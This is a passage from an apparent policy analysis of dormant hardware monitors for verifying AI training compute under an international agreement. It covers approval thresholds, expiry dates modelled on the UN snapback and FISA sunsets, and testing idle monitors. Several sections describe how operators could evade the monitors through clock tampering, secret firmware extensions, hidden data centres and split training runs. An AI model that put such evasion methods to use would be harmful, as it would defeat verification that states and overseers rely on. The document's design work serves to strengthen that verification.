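The alternative is a vote that needs a supermajority. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to get a vote too. But a large enough group could turn the system against a single member, for instance with a rule that slows a kind of chip used mainly in one country. It might do this because of a political quarrel, or to make the leading AI developer share its technology. Major powers would therefore bargain for enough votes to block a change. Still, a state might accept the risk of being outvoted if it feared that another state would become too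 powerful and couldn't tell which state the majority would one day need to restrain.

Aarne and Petrie say that when a change needs *k* of *n* votes to pass, *n* − *k* votes can block it, but this is one too few. Under a 6-of-10 rule, if a state with four votes refuses, the other six votes are still enough to pass the change. Blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which is five in this example.

Raising the voting threshold by one vote can decide whether a great power has a veto. Suppose the United States and China have four votes each and the other eight states have one each, making 16 in all. Either power can block a change alone if it needs 13 votes, because the remaining nine states have only 12 between them, but not if it needs 12.

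| Rule | Who can block activation | Whom the others can outvote | Position of small states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity among three approvers: the United States, China and a bloc of the other eight | Any of the three | Only members of the bloc, in its internal vote | They share one signature |
| 6 of 10, with one vote each | Any five states together | Any state | Each has the same vote as a great power |
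| 13 of 16, with four votes each for the United States and China | Either power, or any four small states | Any small state | They can block as a group, and the two powers need five of them |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the bloc because small states might have little reason to join a system that the great powers run. The bloc could divide its key so that any five of its eight members can sign on the bloc's behalf.

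The 6-of-10 rule seems the best of these for switching on a monitor that answers one agreed question, because it is the only rule under which a suspect great power can't protect itself. The United States and China may refuse to install monitors on those terms. But they would give up less than it appears, because a state that loses a vote can still disconnect the equipment in its own buildings. The agreement would have to treat disconnection as a violation, so that it would at least be visible and have consequences.

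### Updates that change the approval rule

The list of approvers and the value of *k* are part of the firmware, so an update can change them. Petrie and Aarne intend this, since states may join, leave or lose their keys. But a group large enough to pass one update can also take permanent control. Under a 6-of-10 rule, six states could remove the other four and set the new rule at 4-of-6. Four of the six could then remove the remaining two. Those four would control every monitor, although four states could not have activated any under the original rule.

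Changes to the rule should therefore need more signatures than activation does. The device can't distinguish the replacement of a lost key from the expulsion of a state, because both files delete one key from the list. To help separate the two cases, the device could wait 60 days after nine states sign a change, and cancel the change if it receives an objection signed with the old key. A state could then block its own expulsion, while the replacement of a lost key would go ahead because nobody could sign an objection. If the key had been stolen, however, the thief could block its replacement.

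Designers could also put limits on future rules into a part of the device that no update can alter. Aarne and Petrie discuss several forms:

- **A baseline ruleset** would permanently guarantee certain uses of the chip, such as small computations, much as a bill of rights does. They expect this to be very hard to build in early versions. If the baseline itself had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.
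- **Rules about future rules** would bar certain kinds of update. A device can check a number against a limit, but nobody knows how to express a principle such as "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" precisely enough for a device to apply it.
- **A ratchet** would let rules become more permissive but never stricter. The states could achieve much the same result by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only the ones that benefited them. However, owners could then also decline security fixes.

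A dormant monitor has to be able to go from off to on, so a full ratchet would defeat its purpose. But a ratchet could apply to which thresholds the monitor may use. If the original firmware listed three permitted thresholds, the fixed part of the device could allow later updates to delete thresholds but not to add any. That would block one route to surveillance creep, whatever the approvers later agreed. If the listed thresholds became outdated, though, only new hardware could make the monitor useful again.

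### The signature and the legal trigger

A valid set of signatures turns a monitor on, but it doesn't show whether the approvers had a right or a duty to sign. The agreement also needs a legal trigger, a rule that sets what must happen before activation and who decides whether it has happened.

The United Nations wrote an unusual trigger into Security Council resolution 2231, which in 2015 endorsed an agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in return. Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to bring them back. The negotiators avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to *continue* the relief. The resolution's text, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the procedure, which diplomats call the snapback:

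1. A state that is party to the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.
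4. The state that gave notice can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the problem has been resolved.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone by giving notice and then vetoing a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.

In late August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice. On 19 September the Security Council voted on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining, so nobody needed a veto. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Russia objected before the vote that there were no grounds to use the procedure and that the three European states had themselves broken the agreement. The British representative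 answered that the procedure required only one state's notice. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension. It failed, and all 15 members voted exactly as they had before, which is hard to reconcile with a model of independent voters.

Britain and the United States announced that the sanctions would return that weekend. The Russian representative answered, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). Iran called the move null and void.

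The dispute then moved to the bodies that monitor the sanctions. Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes two positions. Russia, China and Iran hold that the Council's involvement ended when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The European states and their supporters hold that the sanctions are back in force, along with the committee that oversees them and its panel of experts. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the committee had no chair and the panel had no members. The disagreement had also kept the Council from agreeing on leaders for its other committees. Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported that the Council's elected members had called this delay the longest in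 its history.

On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed to extend the panel's mandate, which was due to expire nine days later. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), 11 members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. The 2015 negotiators had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring of them.

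### A snapback for monitors

A device could carry out a similar trigger by itself. It would accept a notice signed by one state, wait for a fixed period, and then switch the monitor on unless six states had signed an objection. It would need no chair or panel, and its signed reports would leave less room to dispute whether monitoring had begun. The cryptography can establish that the procedure was followed, but it can't make a government accept the result. A government that rejected the notice could tell its operators not to load it, or to unplug the monitor. Iran said in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments.

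The waiting period also has to suit the activity. A cluster of 100,000 chips can reach the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 29 days, so after a 30-day wait the monitor would start about a day too late. A one-week wait would leave time for talks and still let the monitor cover most of the run.

A one-state trigger is easy to abuse. If each of ten states independently had a 5 per cent chance per year of giving notice without good reason, the chance of at least one such notice in a given year would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. The Iranian procedure limited the harm of a bad notice by fixing the consequences in advance: it could only restore the terms of six existing resolutions. The states could similarly let a single notice start only the weekly yes-or-no answer about the cap, and require a vote for anything more intrusive.

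### Different majorities for on, off and renewal

A monitor can be too hard or too easy to stop if the thresholds for switching it on and off don't match. Suppose ten states share control of a monitor, and six must sign to switch it on. If eight must sign to switch it off, three states can keep it running against the wishes of the other seven. If only three must sign, a state under suspicion needs just two allies to stop it.

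If monitoring should last as long as at least *m* of *n* states support it, then any *n* − *m* + 1 states should be able to end it. For two blocs of four states each and two neutral states, the following numbers would be reasonable.

| Action | Signatures needed out of ten | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on, for the agreed question only | 6 | Any five states |
| Renew on the same terms | 5 | Any six |
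| Switch off early | 6 | Any five |
| Add a question or change the approval rule | 9, followed by a waiting period | Any two |

A bloc would then need both neutral states to start monitoring but only one to continue it, so an inquiry would not end halfway through if one of them changed its mind. Renewal needs fewer votes than activation because the states have already examined the terms. No state can veto renewal. The same rule would have saved the Iran panel's mandate, which 11 of 15 members supported. The drawback is that a data centre's owner could remain under monitoring with only half of the states in favour.

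Adding a question is the hardest step, requiring nine of the ten holders to sign, because it is how a monitor would gain a new purpose. If each holder is available 95 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier, at least nine would be available only 91 per cent of the time, but such a change is rarely urgent. Requiring all ten would lower that figure to 60 per cent and give every state a veto.

Petrie and Aarne's design allows for different thresholds, but the device itself must determine which one applies. If it relied on a label in the file, five states could present a new question as a "renewal". The fixed part of the device should therefore compare the new file with the current one and apply the lower threshold only if nothing but the end date has changed.

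## Making the permission to monitor expire

States that switch on a monitor in a crisis may never get round to switching it off. A sunset clause sets a date on which the power to monitor ends unless someone renews it, so supporters have to act to keep the monitoring and opponents don't have to act to end it. How much protection this gives depends on what stops when the date passes.

### Ending monitoring in law, in the device or by removal

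If the ten states agree to monitor one another's data centres for five years and then don't renew the agreement, nobody may legally monitor after it ends. But the hardware, firmware and signing keys will still be in place, and a monitor with no end date in its settings will keep reporting until someone turns it off. Older orders may also stay valid, as they did after two recent lapses in American surveillance law.

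The approvers can put an end date in the signed file that activates the monitor. When the device's clock reaches that date, the firmware stops collecting and reporting, even if an official wants it to continue. The monitor stays installed, though, and the approvers can restart it within minutes by signing a new file. Records of the monitored period may also survive, because the firmware can delete its own logs but not copies that have left the site.

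Physical removal lasts longest because restarting takes as much work as the original installation. Removing 125,000 plug-in monitors takes about 39 days, and reinstalling them takes another 39. If the monitor is a block of circuits inside the AI chip, the owner can only replace the chip or, if the designers provided a fuse, burn it. Old reports remain in other states' archives even after the monitors are removed.

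### How a FlexHEG update runs out

The FlexHEG design includes a signed end date, but for a different purpose. Aarne and Petrie would have the approvers write a limited lifetime, for example three months, into each firmware update, and an onboard clock in each device would track it. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update when the time runs out, the device locks down and the AI chip stops working. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

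A sunset clause ends a power unless someone renews it. A FlexHEG lifetime instead makes owners accept the approvers' most recently signed rules, so it strengthens the approvers' control as long as they keep signing.

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting owners choose when to update. Each owner would attest to the version it was running, and other states would retaliate against anyone who fell behind. If devices could return to old firmware, an owner could prove it had installed the new rules, then revert and break them. If devices couldn't revert, a state could delay its installation until everyone else had finished, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

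The clock is an obvious target for tampering in either use. An owner facing a lockdown would want it to run slow. With a monitor, an operator hiding a violation would instead want it to run fast so that the permission ended early, while a state that wanted to keep watching would want it to run slow. An operator might also cut the clock's power. A device that has lost the date should turn its monitor off and send a signed message giving the reason, so that the verifier knows to investigate.

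An expired device could return to its baseline ruleset instead of locking down. This ruleset permits a minimum of small-scale computation that no update can take away, so a hospital could keep running a modest diagnostic model while the approvers disagreed. Aarne and Petrie think that if the baseline allowed most work other than AI research and development, expiry would be much less harmful, and states might accept losing their veto over new rules. Major powers would still object to a baseline that kept them out of frontier research indefinitely.

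### Hostages and secret extensions

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign each new update. If they can't agree on the next one, all the chips lock down when the current update expires, even if every approver would have been content to keep the existing rules. An approver could therefore demand concessions in return for its signature. In the worst case, an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, disabling everyone else's chips while its own keep running.

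Aarne and Petrie address this by letting a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current update, but this creates the opposite danger. Suppose three approvers learn of a new risk and all sign an update that lowers the training cap from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If one signature is enough for an extension, one of the three can secretly extend the old version and load the extension in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists, so they continue to allow runs of up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

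| Signatures needed to extend, out of three | Who can force a lockdown by refusing to sign | Who can secretly keep the old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Only all three together |

If an extension needs *e* of *n* signatures, then *e* approvers can keep the old rules in force, and *n* − *e* + 1 can force a lockdown by refusing to sign. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier unless more approvers are added. With ten states as approvers and a threshold of five, a secret extension takes five states and a lockdown takes six.

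Attestation would expose some secret extensions, because each chip could report which version it was running. But a state might say that some of its chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a hidden data centre. If each approver's key sat in a guarantee processor, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, the processor could also stop the key from signing two conflicting updates or extensions.

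Secret extensions are less useful to a cheat if the device only monitors. A chip under FlexHEG rules needs only a valid file to keep computing, even in a hidden building. A monitor, however, is useful only if other states accept its reports, and if a report includes the firmware's hash and the threshold, they can see at once that the rules are out of date.

Aarne and Petrie mention one argument for keeping the veto unchanged. If AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only with the consent of every major party. They think this might be workable if research chips could be separated from the chips that run finished models, so that a lockdown stopped new development but let hospitals and banks keep using existing models. Someone who regards unregulated training as the greatest danger could reasonably accept the hostage problem under that arrangement, but states still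 deciding whether they want an agreement are unlikely to accept it.

### When a monitor lapses and when a licence lapses

A monitor should switch off unless enough states renew its permission. If they forget, the verifier loses information, but the AI chip beside the monitor can keep working. An operating licence for the chip itself needs a different default, because the chip stops when the licence lapses, and a forgotten renewal would leave the owner without its computers. The chip should therefore keep running, or at least fall back to a generous baseline, unless enough states agree to stop it.

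In the basic FlexHEG design, one lifetime covers all the firmware. If the permission to monitor were part of that firmware, failing to renew the permission would lock the chip. The permission therefore belongs in its own signed file with its own end date. Old firmware in a device that only monitors need not block the chip either. The verifier can stop accepting the device's reports until the owner installs the update.

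Missed renewals are likely enough to matter. Suppose three key holders have to renew a permission every three months, any two can do so, and each is available with probability 0.95, as in the earlier examples. One renewal then succeeds about 99.3 per cent of the time, or 0.99275 before rounding. Over five years there are 20 renewals, and the chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.99275<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.135

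or about 13.5 per cent. If all three had to sign, it would be about 95 per cent. With ten holders and a threshold of five, it would be less than 0.01 per cent, provided that their absences were independent.

Suppose the missed renewal takes a week to fix. If the permission for a monitor expired, the verifier learns nothing during that week. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, could do about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly a quarter of the cap. When monitoring resumes, the verifier could add this maximum to the cluster's count, but an honest operator might then appear to have broken the cap. If an operating licence for a million chips expired instead, the owners lose 168 million hours of chip time, worth $336 million at an assumed $2 an hour, before counting any harm to people who depended on the services.

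Renewing the permission annually would reduce the chance of missing at least one renewal in five years to about 3.6 per cent, but an unwanted permission could last up to a year. It would be better for the key holders to start a month before each deadline. If that gives them time for a second, independent attempt, the chance of missing at least one of 20 renewals falls to about 0.1 per cent. A second attempt helps if an official was ill, but not if a key is permanently lost, unless the states can replace it within the month.

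There also has to be a limit on how early approvers can sign renewals. Otherwise they could sign all 20 in one afternoon, and the end dates wouldn't restrain anyone. An ordinary signature doesn't show when someone signed. Aarne and Petrie's proposed key-holding device could add a time stamp, and monitors could then reject any renewal signed more than a month in advance.

A lapse in monitoring can do harm. Aarne and Petrie warn that the parties to an agreement that relies only on verification keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all of it to forbidden work at once, which might start a very fast and dangerous race. A monitor that stopped transmitting without explanation could add to the alarm, because the cause might be expiry, a fault or sabotage. The device should send all the states a warning before its permission ends and a final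 signed message when it does. After that, the outgoing line should stay silent, which the operator can confirm with the optical splitter.

### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

The US Congress has run the longest test of expiry dates on surveillance. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces the history of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then, FISA had let investigators demand records from only four kinds of business, including storage facilities and car rental firms, and only when specific facts gave reason to believe the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible thing", and at first investigators only had to state that they wanted the records for a foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage investigation.

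Congress set the section to expire on 31 December 2005. It then postponed the expiry to February 2006, December 2009, February 2010, February 2011, May 2011 and June 2015. The shortest extension lasted about five weeks and the longest four years.

In 2006 the government began using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. It obtained orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on such requests in secret. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. According to POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, the programme covered every customer of the largest phone companies. Congress extended Section 215 four more times between 2009 and 2011, before the press revealed the programme in the summer of 2013. The deadlines led Congress to vote on schedule, but the public couldn't debate the bulk collection because it didn't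 know about it.

The deadline became more useful once the programme was public. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis, as Klein of the Board later told the Senate. The controversy made renewal harder, and Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015. A day later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which restored it until December 2019 but banned bulk collection. Each request now had to name a specific person, account, address or device.

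The reform left a smaller programme in place. According to POGO, the reform's sponsors added a new power over call records to win the intelligence agencies' support. With one suspect's number, the government could obtain records of the suspect's calls and of the calls of everyone at the other end. The government still collected more than 434 million records in 2018, according to Demand Progress' *Senate hearing shows need to end Trump administration’s power* (2019), a statement by a group that opposed the programme. In June 2018, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting three years of records.

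By late 2019 the NSA had stopped using the power, but the administration still wanted Congress to renew it. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, in effect defended a dormant capability by arguing that adversaries' habits would keep changing and that the agencies might need it later, as Washington Examiner's *NSA vs. civil liberties groups on phone surveillance* reported. Sceptical senators of both parties asked why they should renew a programme that the NSA had been right to shut down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Question Need to Renew Shelved Surveillance Power* (2019).

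Congress extended Section 215 once more, to 15 March 2020. On 11 March, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have renewed the section but ended the call-records power. The Senate passed a different version in May, and the chambers never reconciled the two bills. Section 215 therefore expired even though both chambers had voted to keep it in some form.

The law went back to its October 2001 wording, but a broad grandfather clause exempts earlier cases. The expired powers remain available for investigations that began before the deadline and for possible offences committed before it. The clause has no end date, so an investigation opened in early 2020 can still use them. According to the Justice Department, the court approved three applications for business records in 2025. Either the clause or the older law could have provided the legal basis.

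An AI agreement with a similar clause could leave a monitor running for years at any site that was already under investigation. If the states want to finish open investigations after the general permission ends, they should name the sites and give each investigation its own final date. The device can enforce that date, but it can't verify that an investigation began before the deadline.

### Section 702 at its 2026 deadline

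Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The agencies didn't need a court order for each target. Instead, the surveillance court approved a yearly certification of how the government would choose targets and handle the data. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collected messages that Americans exchanged with those targets, and the FBI could search for those messages without a warrant.

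The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran until 20 April 2026, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026). Congress passed two short extensions while members argued over whether to require a warrant. The second ended on 12 June. By then many Democrats opposed any renewal because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a third extension, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

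Collection continued after the law expired. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and instructions to companies remain in force until their own end dates. The court had approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can collect until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the law's expiry. A company can't refuse because the law has lapsed. Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) reports that Yahoo tried this in 2008, after Section 702's predecessor had expired, and the court ordered it to comply. Companies that disobey a valid instruction face fines of $250,000 a day or more.

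If Congress hasn't acted by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Supporters of Section 702 hoped to restore it sooner by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who urged colleagues to act before the new Congress met in January. After that, he said, "it’s going to be a very different 702". Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

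The nine extra months prevented the sudden loss of intelligence that, according to the Brennan Center, supporters of the law had predicted for June, and they gave Congress time to negotiate without an emergency. But they also meant that the surveillance didn't stop on the date in the law. The same could happen with an AI agreement. If the ten states renewed a three-month permission on the day before their agreement ended, the monitors would keep reporting for almost three months after it ended. The approvers should therefore never sign a file whose end date falls after the agreement's. The fixed part of the device could enforce this if it stored the agreement's end date, but the states would then need a way to change that date if they extended the agreement.

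### Whether sunsets lead to real review

Scholars disagree about what expiry dates achieve. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that they make matters worse. Legislators who worry about a harsh security law accept it more readily if it is temporary, and then renew it without correcting its faults. As a result, a law that might otherwise have failed becomes permanent in practice.

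Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, takes the opposite view and cites Section 702 as evidence that regular renewal makes Congress deliberate. The 2024 renewal partly supports this, since it made 56 changes to the law, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. However, the 2024 law codified approval procedures that the FBI already had, so some of the fall probably came from the bureau's own earlier changes. Supporters and critics disagree about what the figures show.

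Evidence from other countries is mostly discouraging. In Britain, ministers can renew some counter-terrorism powers only if both Houses of Parliament debate and approve the renewal, but the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* finds that these debates don't always properly assess how the powers have worked. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would almost certainly decide whether Australia's Parliament renewed powers to detain and question people in terrorism cases, even though an independent monitor was due to report first. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) concluded that sunsets often fail to end emergency laws, and that their effectiveness depends on the reviews that go with them.

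Outside security, Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976 to eliminate wasteful agencies and rules, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Research on such laws has had mixed results, and several American states later repealed or replaced theirs.

Section 215 supports both sides of this argument. Before 2013, Congress kept renewing it, much as Berman would expect. After the disclosures, the approaching deadline gave reformers leverage, and they won a ban on bulk collection. An end date can give opponents leverage but can't supply information, so it seems most useful when the public and the people who decide on renewal know what has happened since the last renewal.

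The ten states could make that information a condition of renewal. A month before each vote, every state would receive a signed record of which monitors had been on, what question they had been used to answer, how many false alarms they had raised and whether any answer had changed a decision. If the record was missing, the permission would lapse. Four full reviews a year would soon become a formality, so the states might hold one full review a year and use the quarterly signature to confirm that nothing had changed.

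A monitor that has never been on produces no such record, and its supporters can always say, as Coats did, that someone may need it one day. An end date on the permission to monitor doesn't help, because no permission is in force, so the installation itself needs an end date. The agreement could, for example, let operators remove their monitors after ten years unless six of the ten states voted to keep them. The states would lose little if the monitors were plug-in devices, since they could store them and refit them later. If the monitors were built into AI chips, the end date could apply only to new chips, and the old monitors would remain until their owners retired the hardware.

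## Keeping an unused system in working order

If operators can't remove their monitors for ten years, some monitors could sit idle for most of that time before anyone needs them. People notice a fault in a machine they use every day because its output stops or looks wrong. An idle monitor has no output, so nobody can tell whether it works until the states test it or switch it on.

### Hidden faults and the interval between tests

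Engineers have the same problem with emergency valves, alarms and backup generators. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish faults that equipment detects itself, which may take only a few hours to repair, from undetected faults, which can last until the next test or emergency. They measure the effect as average unavailability, the chance that the equipment doesn't work when needed.

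Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture for engineering students at MIT, derives the usual approximation. Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, and engineers test every device, and repair the broken ones, at intervals of T. The chance that a device has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, which is close to λ*t* when the result is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so its average is about

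λT / 2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes the same formula from the functional-safety standard BS EN 61508.

Nobody has published a fault rate for AI monitors, so the table uses an illustrative rate of 2 per cent a year, which is close to the rate in one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples. It also uses the figure of 125,000 monitors from earlier sections.

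| Time between tests | Average share broken | Share broken just before a test | Monitors broken just before a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.08% | 0.17% | About 210 |
| One year | 1% | 2% | About 2,500 |
| Five years | 4.8% | 9.5% | About 11,900 |

Tests also do harm. Golay lists wear, new defects, time out of service and mistakes by the testers, and considers human error typically the most important of these. If each test takes a device out of service for a time *d*, and repairs take little time, the interval that minimises unavailability is √(2*d*/λ). For a one-hour test and a 2 per cent fault rate, this is about 39 days, and the monitors are then unavailable about 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent with yearly tests. For most safety equipment the more frequent schedule would be worthwhile. But a full test of a dormant monitor requires switching it on, and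 the states might reasonably accept an extra 0.8 percentage points of unavailability to avoid eight more activations a year.

A simpler test that leaves the monitor off would find only some faults. HSE gives the example of an emergency valve that develops hidden faults at a rate of 1.6 per cent a year and is fully tested every four years, so it is unavailable 3.2 per cent of the time. A partial test every three months, which moves the valve partway, lowers this to 1.5 per cent. Even hourly partial tests would leave it at 1.4 per cent, because they can't find some of the faults.

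A monitor's self-test could likewise confirm that the device starts, holds its key and loads its firmware, but not that it counts FLOP correctly across thousands of chips. If a quarter of the assumed faults affect only the counting, about 2.5 per cent of monitors would have such a fault after five years without a full test, however often they ran self-tests. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt call the assumption that tests reveal every hidden fault "overly optimistic for many applications", because realistic tests are often impractical or dangerous (*Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, 2016).

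### Faults outside the formula

The formula treats faults as independent, but one firmware error could disable every monitor at once, and spare parts help little against such errors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's answer. With yearly tests and independent faults at 2 per cent a year, two of the three would be broken only about 0.04 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the faults affect all three together, the figure rises to 0.13 per cent, three quarters of it due to the shared faults. Using different manufacturers makes shared hardware faults less likely, but processors that run the same firmware still share its errors.

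Such an error has already affected AI clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a firmware bug at Meta that put solid-state drives into read-only mode during training. Meta's software found and removed the affected servers because the drives were in use. A similar bug in an idle monitor could have gone unnoticed for years.

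Some errors appear only at large scale. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips, describes a storage bottleneck that slowed work on 60 servers but had not appeared in tests on two to four. A FLOP counter that attaches its log to every message could have a similar problem that a laboratory test on a few servers might not reveal.

A monitor can also become useless without any part breaking. The engineers who wrote its firmware may leave, and their replacements may never have seen it run. Golay lists keeping the test team's skills fresh as one benefit of testing.

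Unused firmware still needs security updates. Petrie noted in his 2024 firmware proposal that an attacker can exploit a flawed version indefinitely on chips whose owners haven't updated their rollback protection to block it. The states therefore have to keep reviewing and distributing updates for a monitor they aren't using, and each update creates a risk of mismatched versions.

Training methods change as well. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but only in data centres whose operators weren't trying to deceive them. Accuracy falls when developers split the training between cloud providers.

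Salpekar and colleagues' method is an example of how quickly the patterns can change. In most large runs, when one chip fails, all of them stop and restart together. The new method lets a group of thousands of chips drop out and rejoin while the others carry on. On 98,000 chips, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three. A classifier built around the older pattern might not recognise the new one as a single run. An active monitor would soon encounter the new method, but the developers of a dormant one would have to ask AI companies for up-to-date examples.

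### The record of emergency generators

Nuclear plant operators have decades of experience with equipment that rarely runs, such as the diesel generators that power each plant's safety systems if the grid fails. According to NRC's *Diesel Reliability*, a historical review by the US nuclear regulator, these generators once started on only about 94 per cent of attempts, while the goal for new plants was 99 per cent. The regulator commissioned a study that examined the causes and recommended corrections.

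Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, found that over the most recent ten years the main emergency generators had become less likely to fail to start. Ma also compared the overall failure data, which include test runs, with results from unplanned starts, because a generator that passes its tests may still fail in an emergency.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American nuclear plants bought portable equipment for disasters beyond those they were designed to withstand. In *Flex Equipment Reliability Data*, Linthicum and Powell collected records from 99 plants, up to about 2019. They estimated that portable diesel generators failed to start 4.35 per cent of the time and would fail during about 25 per cent of 24-hour runs. The second estimate is much less certain because it rests on a few failures in very little running time. The plants rarely ran the equipment for more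 than an hour, so nobody knew how well it would work in the long emergencies it was bought for. High staff turnover also made it harder to collect the right data.

These rates don't carry over to a monitor, because a diesel engine has many moving parts, but the problem of short tests does. A monitor that works for an hour may still fail after three weeks, for example when its log outgrows its memory. Dead batteries were also common enough that Linthicum and Powell discuss them separately, and Petrie and Aarne's tamper sensors may need a battery to keep working when the power is off. If the states keep monitors in storage for years, someone has to maintain those batteries. Otherwise the sensors could stop working, or a device might treat the loss of power as tampering and erase its key.

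### Testing a monitor without monitoring anyone

The states could test a dormant system in several ways, which differ in how far they depart from keeping it off.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it may miss | Effect on dormancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests of spare devices | Firmware errors and design faults | Faults in installed devices; problems of scale | None |
| Tests of a sample taken from data centres | How many installed devices have failed | Most of the individual broken devices | None, if testers use no customer data |
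| Dummy workloads on installed monitors | Broken devices and wrong counts | Lost keys and staff who don't know the procedure | The monitor runs, but only on harmless work |
| Scheduled drills | The same faults, plus missing keys and poor procedures | Faults that take more than a few hours to appear | A brief activation with every state's knowledge |
| Permanent operation with little disclosure | Most failures, within days | Wrong answers that look normal | The monitor is no longer dormant |

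Every new firmware version should go through a bench test, ideally on a cluster large enough to reveal problems of scale. Testing a random sample of installed monitors is an easy way to estimate the fault rate. If engineers test 300 and find none broken, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all monitors have failed. But if there are 125,000 monitors, a sample of 300 will miss nearly all the broken ones.

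In a **dummy workload** test, the operator clears the chips of customer data and runs a public program with a known FLOP total. In an hour, 10,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, far below the cap of 10<sup>26</sup>, so the test needs a lower threshold. Someone could misuse that threshold to learn about small training runs, so the monitor should accept it only for a program whose hash is on a list in its firmware. Testing a million chips for one hour a year would cost about $2 million at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

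Meta uses a similar method to find chips that make mistakes without reporting an error. Its engineers run the same training job several times on a server, with the settings fixed so that each run should give identical results, and look for differences. They also compare repeated runs on new servers before using them. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), this check caught more than twice as much silent corruption as the chip supplier's health test. States that relied only on a manufacturer's self-test for their monitors might therefore miss many faults.

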